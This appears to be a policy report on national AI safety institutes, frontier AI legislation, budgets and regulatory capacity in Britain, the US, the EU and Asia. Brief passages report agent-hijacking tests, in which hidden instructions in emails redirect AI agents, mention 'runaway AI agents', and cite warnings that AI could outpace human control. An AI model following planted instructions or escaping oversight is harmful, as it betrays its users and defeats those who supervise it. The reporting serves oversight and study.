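Its tests have found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. It has also published large experiments in Science on how AI models persuade people.

The most influential measurement is probably the length of the cyber tasks that AI can complete alone, based on the time a human expert would need. The institute found that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, the doubling time had fallen to under five months with newer models, and the strongest models since then were improving even faster (Woollacott, 2026, *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*).

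If the length of tasks that AI models can handle doubles every eight months, it grows 2.8-fold in a year, but if it doubles every five months, it grows 5.3-fold. Suppose a law took two years to pass and its drafters planned for the slower trend, but the faster one turned out to be right. They would expect models to handle tasks eight times as long by the time the law took effect, but the models would actually handle tasks about 28 times as long.

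The AI Security Institute also tested leading open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights (the numbers that make a model work) so that anyone can run a copy. It found that they performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If a closed model shows a dangerous ability in January, an open one might therefore have it between May and August. A law that relied on closed models' safeguards would delay wider access to that ability by roughly the same four to seven months.

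MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed weak safeguards for "irreversible release" among ten gaps in British law. They would need this sort of number to close that gap, but no British rule uses it yet.

The institute has also written about the limits of its methods. In October 2026 it published technical guidance on gaps in how people evaluate advanced models (Daws 2026, *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*). Legislators writing a test into a statute should probably read that guidance before the headline results.

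### The letter of 29 November 2026

The institute's clearest attempt to influence a prime minister was *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), signed by its director, Henry de Zoete, and its director of research, Nate Burnikell. They told Burnham that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They thought, though they were very unsure, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

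They also wrote that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence showed these techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Clear evidence of a sharp acceleration might arrive only after it had begun, according to the passages in Self (2026), in *Burnham*.

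That last point is a version of Collingridge's dilemma. It gave Burnham a reason to act soon, though the passages he read to MPs the next day describe a danger but propose no rule.

Burnham supplied four principles himself and asked the institute to publish its letter the same afternoon. Byrne, the committee's chair, told him that the four principles echoed many of those in the committee's report of 18 November. The table compares the two sets. The wording of the principles follows the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), and the matches are approximate.

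| Burnham's principle | What it asks for | Nearest gap in the committee's report |
|---|---|---|
| Control | AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in | Controls on internal deployment, training and containment |
| Transparency | Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents | Mandatory incident reporting |
| Independent verification | Independent experts can check how developers manage risks | Independent verification of safety claims |
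| AI for good | AI serves science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors | Partly, safeguards for irreversible release |

The principles do not cover several of the gaps the committee identified, including the lack of legal powers to access models, a power to halt a release, liability for harm, and protection for whistleblowers. Most of these would need an act of Parliament.

### How much of this came from the institute

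Burnham gave the institute a lot of credit. He quoted the letter at length, called the institute a "global asset", and praised Sunak for setting it up. The official statement also mentions conversations with the institute's staff in the preceding days.

But the letter arrived only the day before he spoke, and in Byrne's transcript Burnham says he took considerable advice before the hearing. Officials had probably been working on the four principles for an international agreement for some time, and the letter gave the prime minister a public reason to announce them. The institute's staff could have contributed to that earlier work, but no public record shows who drafted what.

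The institute was one of several influences on Burnham's intervention. In September he had promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's 2027 G20 presidency. The week before the hearing, the Department for Work and Pensions had to take services offline because of an attack that he said AI tools had enabled. On 28 November he spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. He told MPs that his intervention had come from the institute and from his talks with the companies and other leaders.

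When Burnham explained independent verification, he said the experts might work inside the AI labs. This idea seems more likely to have come from the companies, since Anthropic had already announced a similar arrangement for METR. The evidence is weak, though, because other people had suggested similar things.

We also can't treat the committee's report as a source entirely separate from the institute. The institute gave evidence on the first day of the committee's inquiry, 13 October, alongside senior officials and after representatives of four AI companies, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). If Burnham borrowed from the committee, some of what he borrowed may have come from the institute.

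The institute's influence is easiest to see in how Burnham described the problem. He could support the claim that AI was accelerating its own development by quoting civil servants who ran their own tests. Otherwise he would have had to rely mainly on company executives, and many MPs would have discounted the claim as marketing. The institute's influence is harder to see in the principles themselves, which are so general that almost anyone working on AI safety could have proposed them.

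### Why Britain still has no AI statute

In Britain, expertise has not yet led to the promised legislation. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation for the few companies developing the most powerful models, and the government made a similar commitment in that year's King's Speech. Rough (2026) notes in *AI safety*, a briefing for MPs, that the government has not introduced the legislation. A 2026 act on crime and policing lets ministers make regulations on AI safety, particularly about illegal AI-generated content, but they had not used the power by mid-October.

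The UK government's promise to legislate weakened during 2025, as its answers to Parliament show. In March, a minister asked about regulatory powers for the institute said the government was clear in its ambition to legislate (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). In October, when a peer asked about giving the institute binding functions, Baroness Lloyd replied that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). The government had taken the same approach in 2022, before it had a testing team.

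A year later the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", as Breese (2026) reports in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*. He argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the data centres and its copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. A technology lawyer told Tech Policy Press that Narayan was overstating the law, because a developer who trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the owners, which is different from a ban. Neither of Narayan's reasons involved the institute's tests.

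On 6 December 2026, six days after Burnham called for independent checks, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law that would require them. He told the BBC that a British AI law could cut the country off from the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). He also cited the concentration of advanced AI development in the United States and China, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). His position is compatible with Burnham's, since Burnham wants an international agreement.

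This is good evidence for the political view on whether a government legislates at all. It can't be used to test the weak claim about a rule's content, because Britain has no frontier AI rule to examine. A respected institute may even have made delay easier, because ministers can point to its tests as proof that somebody is already checking. The British government also responded to the summer's runaway AI agents by building more capacity, in the form of a new incident response team, rather than writing a rule.

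### One American body with three names

The United States set up its AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) at almost the same time as Britain set up its own. In August 2024 the American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The American and British institutes then jointly tested a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before the companies released them. As in Britain, no law required the companies to take part.

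In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because President Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence".

Some of the US AI Safety Institute's methods outlasted its first change of name. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, its staff published work on agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email. That September, the renamed institute used such tests on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and found them much more likely than American models to follow the hidden instructions. The new administration had shifted its focus from the safety of American models to competition with China, but the staff used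 a test they already knew how to run. This is a small example of what the early-expertise view predicts, though it covers only eight months.

The centre's leadership has been much less stable. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that his successor, Fall, resigned in July after three months. An official at the Commerce Department, NIST's parent department, said everyone had understood that Fall's appointment was temporary. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. Commerce officials expected to name a permanent head within weeks but had not done so by November.

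The centre also stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems were performing, and in August members of Congress began asking why. In November two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked by the White House to report informally to a White House office. The story, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), includes no direct response from the White House to questions about the centre.

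### Lost independence or greater influence

Critics worry that the White House could change or suppress the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could happen, since the centre could have the president's attention without being free to publish findings he dislikes.

Publication may have stopped before the reporting arrangement began, so the end of publication is not clear evidence of lost independence. Congress was already asking about it in August, and in November the former officials described the arrangement as recent. Other possible causes include the loss of two directors, a shortage of staff, and a decision to treat more of the results as secret.

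There is some evidence that American reviews now matter more to the White House. In September, it asked developers to withhold new models from British testers until US agencies had finished their own reviews. But those agencies may have included intelligence services that do their own testing, so the request is weak evidence about the centre in particular.

The accord that six companies signed at the White House that month suggests the opposite. It relies on the companies' own controls and on auditors they hire, and as of early November the administration had not said how it would monitor them. The president might have given that job to the government's own testing centre if he had trusted it.

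The government's response to an unwelcome result would be more informative. If the centre found a serious fault in an American company's model and the White House delayed the release, that would be strong evidence of influence, even if the report were never published. If no delay ever happens and the reports stay secret, outsiders won't be able to tell whether the centre found nothing or was ignored. Legislators and later staff can build on published findings, but the American centre has stopped publishing just as Congress and the states are writing their first rules.

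### New York's new office

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, creates an office to oversee large frontier AI developers within the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurance companies. The developers must publish safety frameworks and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours.

The office will therefore begin inside an organisation of financial examiners, lawyers and cybersecurity specialists. It is unclear how many of its staff will have tested an AI model, or who will lead the technical work. People who think early expertise matters would expect the office to treat AI developers somewhat like banks, with regular filings, questions about internal controls, and fines for late reports. That approach could work fairly well for a law mostly about disclosure, but would be less suited to finding out whether a framework's tests are any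 good.

Legislators set the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents in New York's AI law before the Department of Financial Services had any role in it. The deadline was already in the bill they passed in June 2025, when the attorney general was to enforce it. The department got its role only in that December's deal between the governor and the legislature. Because the department has required banks and insurers to report cybersecurity incidents within 72 hours since 2017, the AI deadline is easily mistaken for its staff's work. The legislators either copied a familiar deadline or chose the same one by coincidence.

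### South Korea and Japan

South Korea opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2024, inside a government-funded electronics research institute. The National Assembly passed the country's AI Basic Act a month later. The safety institute's staff can hardly have influenced the Act, which legislators had been negotiating since long before the institute opened, but the Act did give the institute a basis in law.

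Staff at South Korea's AI safety institute had more time to influence the details of the AI Basic Act, because it did not take effect until January 2026 and left important definitions to a government decree. The decree applies the safety duties to advanced models that were trained with at least 10²⁶ operations and meet other conditions. President Biden's 2023 order used the same number. The South Korean government already had the institute's experts when it chose this threshold, but it still used a familiar number. The experts may have advised this, since a common threshold is convenient for companies that sell in several countries.

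Japan launched its AI safety institute in February 2024, about fifteen months before Parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025. The institute is part of a public agency that promotes information technology, and in September 2024 it published guides to evaluating AI safety and to red teaming. The Act calls for companies to cooperate with the government, but it sets no fines and doesn't make the institute's guides compulsory.

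| Country | Institute begins | National AI law passed |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | November 2023 | None on frontier AI |
| United States | November 2023 | None on frontier AI |
| Japan | February 2024 | May 2025, without fines |
| South Korea | November 2024 | December 2024, with modest fines |

Of the four countries, the one that passed the strictest law had given its experts the least time to work beforehand. Four cases are far too few to establish a pattern or to conclude that experts weaken laws. Japan has long preferred guidance to penalties in technology policy, and its companies had lobbied for a light approach. But the order of events does not support the idea that an early institute leads to binding rules.

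### Which rules come from an institute's work

The compute threshold, the most important measure in current AI law, can't have come from either of the first two institutes. President Biden's order set it at 10²⁶ operations on 30 October 2023, before either institute had opened. EU negotiators chose a lower number about five weeks later, when both institutes were still hiring. Experts who later joined an institute may have advised on these numbers, but the institutes had not yet done any work to base them on.

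The history of the duty to publish a safety framework is better documented. The idea came from outside government, and the British government later helped spread it. In September 2023 METR, an outside evaluator, proposed that developers commit in advance to stop or add safeguards when a model reached a dangerous capability. Anthropic, a developer, published the first such policy the same month. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments persuaded 16 companies to make similar promises. California, New York and Illinois later wrote versions of them into law.

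The institutes have most clearly influenced testing methods. Several other national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, use Inspect, the British institute's testing software. Such a tool can influence later rules without anyone intending it. If most evaluators already write their tests in one format, officials who need a standard test will find it easiest to choose a test in that format.

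The British institute's limits also influenced the committee's list of gaps. MPs put the lack of legal powers to access models second, and the main example of that problem is the institute's dependence on voluntary cooperation.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest another route that wouldn't need an AI statute. The institute could help set requirements for firms that test AI in critical infrastructure, and Britain's national accreditation body could certify the firms that met them. That would give government departments a predictable list of potential suppliers. They note that this would take the institute beyond its current remit, so ministers would have to agree.

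The Prime Minister's Office has said the institute will publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20 meeting in Miami. If these include a specific test, or define the point at which AI counts as improving itself, other governments could copy the text into law. Anyone could then compare their statutes with the institute's draft line by line.

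## How funding cycles build and drain capacity

An agency's first staff can influence its rules for decades only if someone keeps paying them, or at least pays successors who can use what they built. Government budgets rarely extend that far. The American centre for testing AI is funded one year at a time, the British institute for about three years, and the EU's AI Office under a seven-year plan.

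### Annual appropriations in the United States

Congress funds most agencies in two steps. It first passes a law authorising a programme, which sets out what the agency may do and often how much Congress may spend on it. It then appropriates the money in a separate law each year. The two amounts can differ widely. For fiscal 2024, Congress had authorised about $15.6 billion for the National Science Foundation, which funds basic research, but appropriated only about $9.1 billion.

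The fiscal year starts on October 1, and Congress last passed all its regular spending laws on time for fiscal 1997. When Congress is late, agencies usually run on a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that holds spending near the previous year's level and generally bars new activities. A manager expecting a bigger budget can't safely offer anyone a job until the regular law passes. The Biden administration announced the American AI centre in November 2023, while agencies were running on a continuing resolution, and Congress didn't pass the law with the centre's first dedicated money until March 2024, more than five months into the fiscal year.

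Agencies don't always spend what Congress appropriates. In July 2026, members of the House Science Committee asked Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, about nearly $1 billion in delayed research grants and large gaps between planned and actual spending. He said he didn't know the details, according to *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026). He also said federal research funding would fall overall in 2027, though the government would spend $5 billion promoting AI in science. That is 500 times the AI centre's annual budget, so a general shortage of money for AI can't explain why the centre is small.

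An annual funding vote can also close a technical body without changing the law that created it. Congress set up the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise it on technical questions. It stopped funding the office in 1995, when the office had about 140 permanent staff, but the law that created the office is still in force.

### British spending reviews

In Britain, the Treasury sets each department's budget for several years at a time. The June 2025 spending review covered day-to-day spending until 2028–29 and investment until 2029–30, with the next review planned for 2027. Parliament still votes on the money every year but rarely changes the plan, so the head of the AI Security Institute can offer two-year contracts without worrying much about the next vote.

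The institute's founding paper promised that the government would continue the 2024–25 level of funding every year for the rest of the decade, as long as the institute could show that it still needed the money. But a new government can ignore such a promise. In August 2024, a few weeks after taking office, Labour shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects that it said its predecessors had never funded, including a supercomputer in Edinburgh. In its 2025 review, the government revived the Edinburgh machine with up to £750 million. A department can also move money between programmes, so the institute competes with everything else its department does.

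### The EU's seven-year budget

The EU sets seven-year ceilings on each broad area of spending, and every member government has to agree to them. The current plan runs from 2021 to 2027. Within it, the governments and the European Parliament adopt a budget each year, which also fixes the number of permanent posts. This system makes sudden deep cuts unlikely, but it also makes it hard for a new office to grow, because the office needs posts from elsewhere in the Commission or contract staff paid from an existing programme.

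In July 2025 the Commission proposed a budget of almost €2 trillion for 2028–2034, including a competitiveness fund of about €409 billion that would support AI among many other technologies. Most of that fund would go to companies and researchers, so the AI Office might not gain more inspectors even if the final budget is generous.

The54's *Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution* (2026), an October open letter from a group of entrepreneurs and scientists, warned that whatever this budget leaves out "will not exist before 2035". The group wanted investment in European AI, not funding for regulators. The warning also seems too strong, because the Commission created the AI Office in January 2024, three years into a budget that governments had agreed before anyone proposed the AI Act. But the Office had to start with whatever the Commission could spare, which may be part of the reason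 it grew slowly.

### The three budgets compared

Transformer compared the British institute's first £100 million with €46.5 million for the AI Office, using figures from the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. The table adds the American centre's budget and a more recent British figure, and converts everything at Transformer's 2025 exchange rates.

| Body | Budget | In dollars | What it covers |
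|---|---|---|---|
| British institute at launch | £100 million, announced April 2023 | $135 million | Start-up money for the original taskforce, which was also meant to build up Britain's own AI capabilities |
| British institute recently | About £66 million a year | $89 million a year | Government funding for the institute; separate public programmes supply much of its computing |
| American centre | Up to $10 million, fiscal 2026 | $10 million a year | A ceiling for one year, within the budget of its parent agency |
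| AI Office | €46.5 million, reported in 2025 | $55 million | The Office as a whole; the number of years is unclear |

The two annual figures are the safest to compare. They put the British institute's funding at roughly nine times the American centre's. The American figure leaves out any testing by intelligence agencies, so the gap between the two governments may be smaller.

The European number is much harder to use because it could cover either one year or the four years from 2024 to 2027. If it covers one year, the AI Office gets more than half as much as the British institute. If it covers four, the Office gets less than $14 million a year, or about €11.6 million. Its 145 staff would cost €14.5 million a year at an assumed €100,000 each, so some of their pay would have to come from another part of the Commission's budget. Either way, only part of the money goes on supervising advanced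 models, because half the staff do other work.

### What $10 million buys

Suppose a specialist costs the American centre $300,000 a year, including benefits, equipment, office costs and a salary of just under $200,000, which is about the ceiling on the main federal pay scale. Twenty specialists then cost $6 million, and managers, lawyers and security cost another $1 million. That leaves $3 million of a $10 million budget for testing. If computing, outside experts and volunteers cost $150,000 per model, the centre can run 20 tests a year. These are round numbers, and a test with laboratory work could cost several times as much.

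Suppose Congress cuts the budget to $7 million for one year. The centre loses six specialists at the start of that year, which saves $1.8 million, and runs eight fewer tests, which saves $1.2 million. Congress then restores the money, but the centre needs a year to find replacements and get them security clearances. In their first year, the new staff do half as much work as their colleagues.

| Year | Budget | Specialists | Tests |
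|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | $10 million | 20 | 20 |
| Cut | $7 million | 14 | 12 |
| Money restored | $10 million | 14 | 14 |
| Replacements arrive | $10 million | 20 | 17 |
| Full recovery | $10 million | 20 | 20 |

The centre loses 17 tests over three years, although the $3 million cut from its budget would have paid for only six at the earlier average of $500,000 per test, including salaries. In the year after the cut, the centre also has $2.7 million that it can't spend on staff or tests, and Congress may conclude that the centre asked for too much.

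The director could instead keep all 20 specialists and run no tests for a year. That would mean 20 fewer tests, but the staff could use the time to design new ones. This makes sense only if the director expects the money to come back, and annual budgets give little assurance that it will.

A cut like this also complicates the claim that an agency's founding staff determine its long-term approach. If the six who leave include the people who designed the tests, the remaining staff may keep running the old tests because none of them can write new ones. An outsider who sees the same methods thirty years later might credit the founders, when the cause was a budget cut in the agency's fourth year.

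### The House bill on the American centre

On June 25, 2026, the House Science Committee unanimously advanced a bill to give the American centre a basis in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill, by the California Republican Jay Obernolte, would authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032, twice the current ceiling. At the example's prices, that would pay for 40 specialists and 40 tests if overheads also doubled.

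Obernolte himself called the amount insufficient. He offered amendments to raise it to $100 million a year and to remove a cap on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire, but he withdrew both. He said nobody could yet know how much money the centre needed. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also wanted a higher number, but not one that would endanger the bill. The cap matters as much as the money, because a centre with $100 million and a low limit on experts would have to spend most of it on contractors.

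The full House does not seem to have voted on the bill since then. Obernolte is also leading a bipartisan draft that would give the centre a legal basis, set rules for frontier models and limit many state AI laws. Including the centre in a larger package could get it through Congress, but would also tie it to a dispute over state powers that has little to do with testing.

In the Senate, Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a different bill on September 24. It would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department and allow civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026).

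Either bill would make it harder for a president to abolish the body by order, but its staff would still depend on money that Congress appropriates each year. The Office of Technology Assessment closed after Congress stopped funding it.

### The call for 160 staff in Brussels

AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a Czech news item, reported in September that eight think tanks and dozens of experts had asked the Commission in an open letter to increase its enforcement staff to 160 by 2030. Christoph had already traced the figure in May to a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models.

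The letter is probably the one researchers and campaigners sent in July to the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, and to Virkkunen. CERNAI, a research centre at the University of Pavia whose director signed the letter, names the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell among the signatories. But CERNAI describes the letter as a call for the Commission to make full use of its powers, and Soares describes it similarly. The request for 160 people may have been a small part of the letter, or AI Founders may have combined the letter with Pour Demain's report.

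The target looks reachable if it covers both of the Office's enforcement units, which had 72 people in July. They would need 88 more by the end of 2030, or about 20 a year on top of replacing everyone who leaves. If the target covers only the safety unit, that unit would need about 28 a year.

Most of that hiring would happen under the next seven-year budget. At €100,000 a year each, 160 people would cost €112 million over seven years, less than 0.01% of what the Commission has proposed to spend. The main obstacle is therefore getting the posts, since every other part of the Commission wants them too.

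### Whether money follows incidents

If disasters loosen budgets, governments should have found more money for testing soon after the Hugging Face breach of July 2026.

By November 2025, the EU's AI Office already planned to add 53 staff because it was taking on more of the AI Act's enforcement and a sandbox scheme, according to MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*. Some reports, including one by Fortune (2026), presented the 38 posts proposed for the Office as an expansion under way, but those posts may be what was left of the plan for 53. The Office may also have meant to fill the other 15 by moving existing staff.

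Complaints about money also predated the incident. On May 18, five members of the European Parliament from several political groups wrote to the Commission that the Office's resources did not seem to match its future tasks, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* (2026). The Office and its outside evaluators had been struggling to get access to some models, including Anthropic's Mythos, which may have worried legislators more than any previous accident.

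The American committee vote also came about a month before the breach. Within days of the breach, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to keep the ability to slow down or shut off any model that cost $100 million or more to train. The Senate bill followed in September. Both bills would put new duties or penalties on companies at little cost to the Treasury, and so far the incident seems to have led to legislation faster than funding. Britain's new incident response team could be an exception, but it is unclear whether the government provided new funds for it.

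Budgets take a while to change, so a few months may be too short a time to judge. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress raised the budget of the Securities and Exchange Commission from about $514 million in fiscal 2002 to about $716 million in 2003. The commission spent only about $620 million of that, largely because it couldn't hire accountants and other specialists fast enough, and Congress had to pass a separate law in July 2003 to simplify the hiring. An AI regulator would probably take longer to turn new money into staff, because the commission was already well established and could recruit from a field with hundreds of thousands of trained people.

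### Fees paid by the industry

A regulator can also charge the companies it regulates. American drug regulation is the best-studied example. By the early 1990s, companies often waited more than two years for the FDA to decide on a new drug. A 1992 law let the agency charge them for reviews if it agreed to meet deadlines. In fiscal 2026, the fee for a full application with clinical data was about $4.7 million.

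The money had a large effect. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, reported in 2002 that the FDA's drug review staff had grown by 77% in eight years, from about 1,300 to about 2,300. The median approval time for standard drugs fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues concluded in *Health Affairs* in 2003 that reviews were faster because the FDA had more staff, and that it made little difference whether fees or taxes paid for the staff. Congress could in principle have achieved the same result with ordinary appropriations, but had not.

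Fees also affected which kinds of capacity the FDA built. At first the law let the agency spend them only on reviewing new drugs. In 2002 Congress allowed some spending on the safety of drugs already on sale, and in 2007 it removed most of the remaining limits. For the first ten years, the FDA could use the money to hire people to speed up approvals but not to watch for harm afterwards. An AI regulator that charged only for tests before release might end up equally weak at monitoring models in use.

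The deadlines may also have done harm. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in 2008 that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to be withdrawn later for safety reasons. FDA staff replied that they found no significant difference in the agency's own records, so the finding remains disputed.

Industry fees now pay for about two-thirds of the FDA's work on human drugs. The authority to charge them expires every five years, next in September 2027, and before each renewal the agency negotiates its performance goals with the industry. This gives companies a regular say in how their regulator works. As a safeguard, Congress lets the FDA collect the fees only if ordinary appropriations stay above a set level, so legislators can't simply replace public money with industry money.

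The fees haven't made the FDA independent of politics either. During the 2025 government shutdown, it could keep reviewing drugs with fees it had already collected, but it couldn't accept new applications that required a fee. That spring, the health department had announced about 3,500 job cuts at the agency. It said the cuts would spare drug reviewers, but reviewers had relied on many of the people who left.

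The EU's law on large online platforms offers a closer model for AI. Since 2023 the Commission has charged each of the largest platforms up to 0.05% of its worldwide annual net income to cover the cost of supervising it. Companies do not negotiate the Commission's goals in return, which removes one of the main objections to the American system. But platforms that make a loss pay nothing, so a similar fee would miss unprofitable AI developers. A fee based on revenue or training compute would avoid this.

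A bigger difference from drugs is the small number of companies. If six developers shared the $100 million a year that Obernolte suggested, each would pay less than $17 million, a small expense for a large developer. But the regulator would lose a sixth of its income whenever one of them left the market or successfully challenged its fee in court. Meta and TikTok won such a challenge to their platform fees in September 2025 because the Commission had set out its calculation method in the wrong kind of legal act. The court left the fees in place for up to a year while the Commission corrected this.

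## Which capacities a new AI regulator needs first

A new regulator usually gets its funding gradually, so its head has to choose which of six capacities to staff first: evaluating models, turning technical findings into legal text, obtaining and using access to models, contracting outside work, receiving and investigating incident reports, and hiring quickly at competitive pay.

One way to rank capacities is by whether an agency without them will make bad choices that are hard to reverse, how long they take to build, and whether the agency can buy them. The first criterion should count most, because an agency can usually recover from starting late on a capacity that doesn't affect its first rule.

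### What regulators lack

The most direct evidence comes from the Alan Turing Institute's *Common Regulatory Capacity for AI*, a 2022 study that the British government commissioned. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the researchers first had to make their own list of British regulators because no complete one existed. The list ranged from the Bank of England to the Farriers Registration Council, which oversees people who shoe horses. The researchers then interviewed staff at large, medium and small regulators and piloted a questionnaire.

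Regulators of every size reported gaps. The one they stressed most was in absorptive capacity, an organisation's ability to take in knowledge about AI, share it among its staff and use it. They mostly blamed weak senior leadership. They also had trouble attracting and keeping specialists, and people at different agencies used different words for the same thing.

These interviews show what staff thought was missing a few months before ChatGPT came out. Staff at a regulator that had never tested a model might not have known that they needed to test one.

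In February 2024 the government offered regulators £10 million to develop tools and expertise. Thomas and Krook welcomed the money in *What does the government's white paper consultation response mean*, but thought regulators would need more. If a specialist costs £100,000 a year, £10 million would pay for 100 specialists for one year, shared among all the regulators involved.

In *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023) divided two executive orders and one act of Congress into 45 requirements for American agencies. In October and November 2022, they searched for public evidence that agencies had met each one. They found that agencies had carried out 27% of the requirements and missed 16%, but they couldn't determine the status of 58%.

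Of 41 agencies that probably had to publish a plan for regulating AI, only five had done so. Of 220 agencies that may have had to list their own uses of AI, 76% had published no list. Size seems to have mattered a lot, since 47 of the 125 agencies with more than 400 employees had a list, compared with only 5 of the 95 smaller ones. But some small agencies may have had no AI to report, and the rules were unclear about whether they still had to file.

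The government did especially badly on hiring. Its personnel office missed the deadlines for creating a job category for AI specialists and for estimating how many each agency needed. Vague orders also caused problems. When the researchers asked a member of the responsible committee which agencies had to write a plan, they got no answer.

Reporting has improved since then. Brookings (2026) found that the number of reported AI uses grew fivefold between 2023 and 2025, to more than 3,600 at 41 agencies. But oversight offices can still be short-staffed. The Pentagon assigned an office to oversee the military's responsible use of AI in 2022, and by February 2026 that office had filled three of its ten authorised posts, according to Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*.

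Financial regulators report similar shortages. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) surveyed 130 central banks and other financial authorities, and 47% named a lack of talent as an obstacle to using AI themselves. 79% chose investment in supervisory tools, skills and test environments as a priority for overseeing AI. Only 24% collected data on how the industry uses AI, and 43% had no plans to start within two years, according to Reuters' *Global regulators trail banks in AI as Mythos raises oversight concerns* (2026). An authority without this data will have trouble deciding which uses a rule should cover.

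### The six capacities compared

The times below are rough estimates for a government that starts with few AI specialists.

| Capacity | Does its absence distort lasting choices? | Time to build | Can an agency buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluating models | Yes: officials pick measures they can count, and companies organise themselves around those | One to two years: testers are scarce and need practice as a team | Partly: firms sell tests, but the agency has to judge them |
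| Turning findings into legal text | Yes: correcting a bad definition or exemption may take a new law | About a year: few people know both fields, so lawyers and engineers have to learn to work together | Partly: outsiders can draft, but officials have to interpret and defend the text |
| Obtaining and using access | Yes: legislators may not reopen a statute that leaves out a right of access | Months for voluntary access, years for a legal right | No: a contractor still needs the developer's consent or the state's authority |
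| Contracting outside work | A little: a bad contract ends, and the next can be better | Three to six months: other departments already have buyers | Mostly: the agency can borrow buyers, but not the technical judgment |
| Handling incident reports | Somewhat: nobody can recover reports that companies never filed, but officials can improve the form | Weeks for a reporting channel, a year or more for investigators | Partly: security firms can investigate, but companies may not trust them with secrets |
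| Hiring quickly at competitive pay | Indirectly: the other capacities arrive after the rule | Weeks if the law allows exceptions, years if it doesn't | No: secondments help, but only the government can change its pay and hiring rules |

A new AI regulator needs the capacity to hire first, although slow hiring doesn't by itself produce a bad rule. Every other capacity depends on hiring, and a very small staff can get an exemption from normal pay and recruitment rules. Even the highest American federal pay scales stop at about $250,000, according to the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*. Lawrence and colleagues cite an estimate that less than 2% of new machine learning PhDs went into government in 2020, while 60% went to companies. Gardhouse and colleagues think the shortage is worst for people who understand AI agents.

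Evaluation and legal drafting come next, and an agency should build them together, because lawyers may not know which technical details a rule must specify and testers may not know that a court will need them. Suppose a lawyer writes a rule for any model that "can carry out a cyber-attack unaided". A tester finds that a model succeeds in 20% of attempts, so it will probably fail if given one attempt but succeed at least once in ten independent ones. Whether the rule applies depends on how many attempts it allows, how long each may last and how much computing power the model may use.

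Access to models depends more on law than on staff, so a government must consider it before passing its first statute. In April 2026 the British institute was the only government body outside the United States that Anthropic allowed to test its Mythos model, and it published findings six days after the announcement, as The New York Times reported. In June the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to get licences before releasing its two most advanced models to any foreigner. The company couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone until 1 July, according to the University of Surrey.

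The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, wants a dedicated regulator that can compel developers to provide models for testing, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). Such a British power would not have helped in June, so the Surrey paper recommends that governments negotiate guarantees of access with each other. That is a job more for diplomats than for a new agency's engineers.

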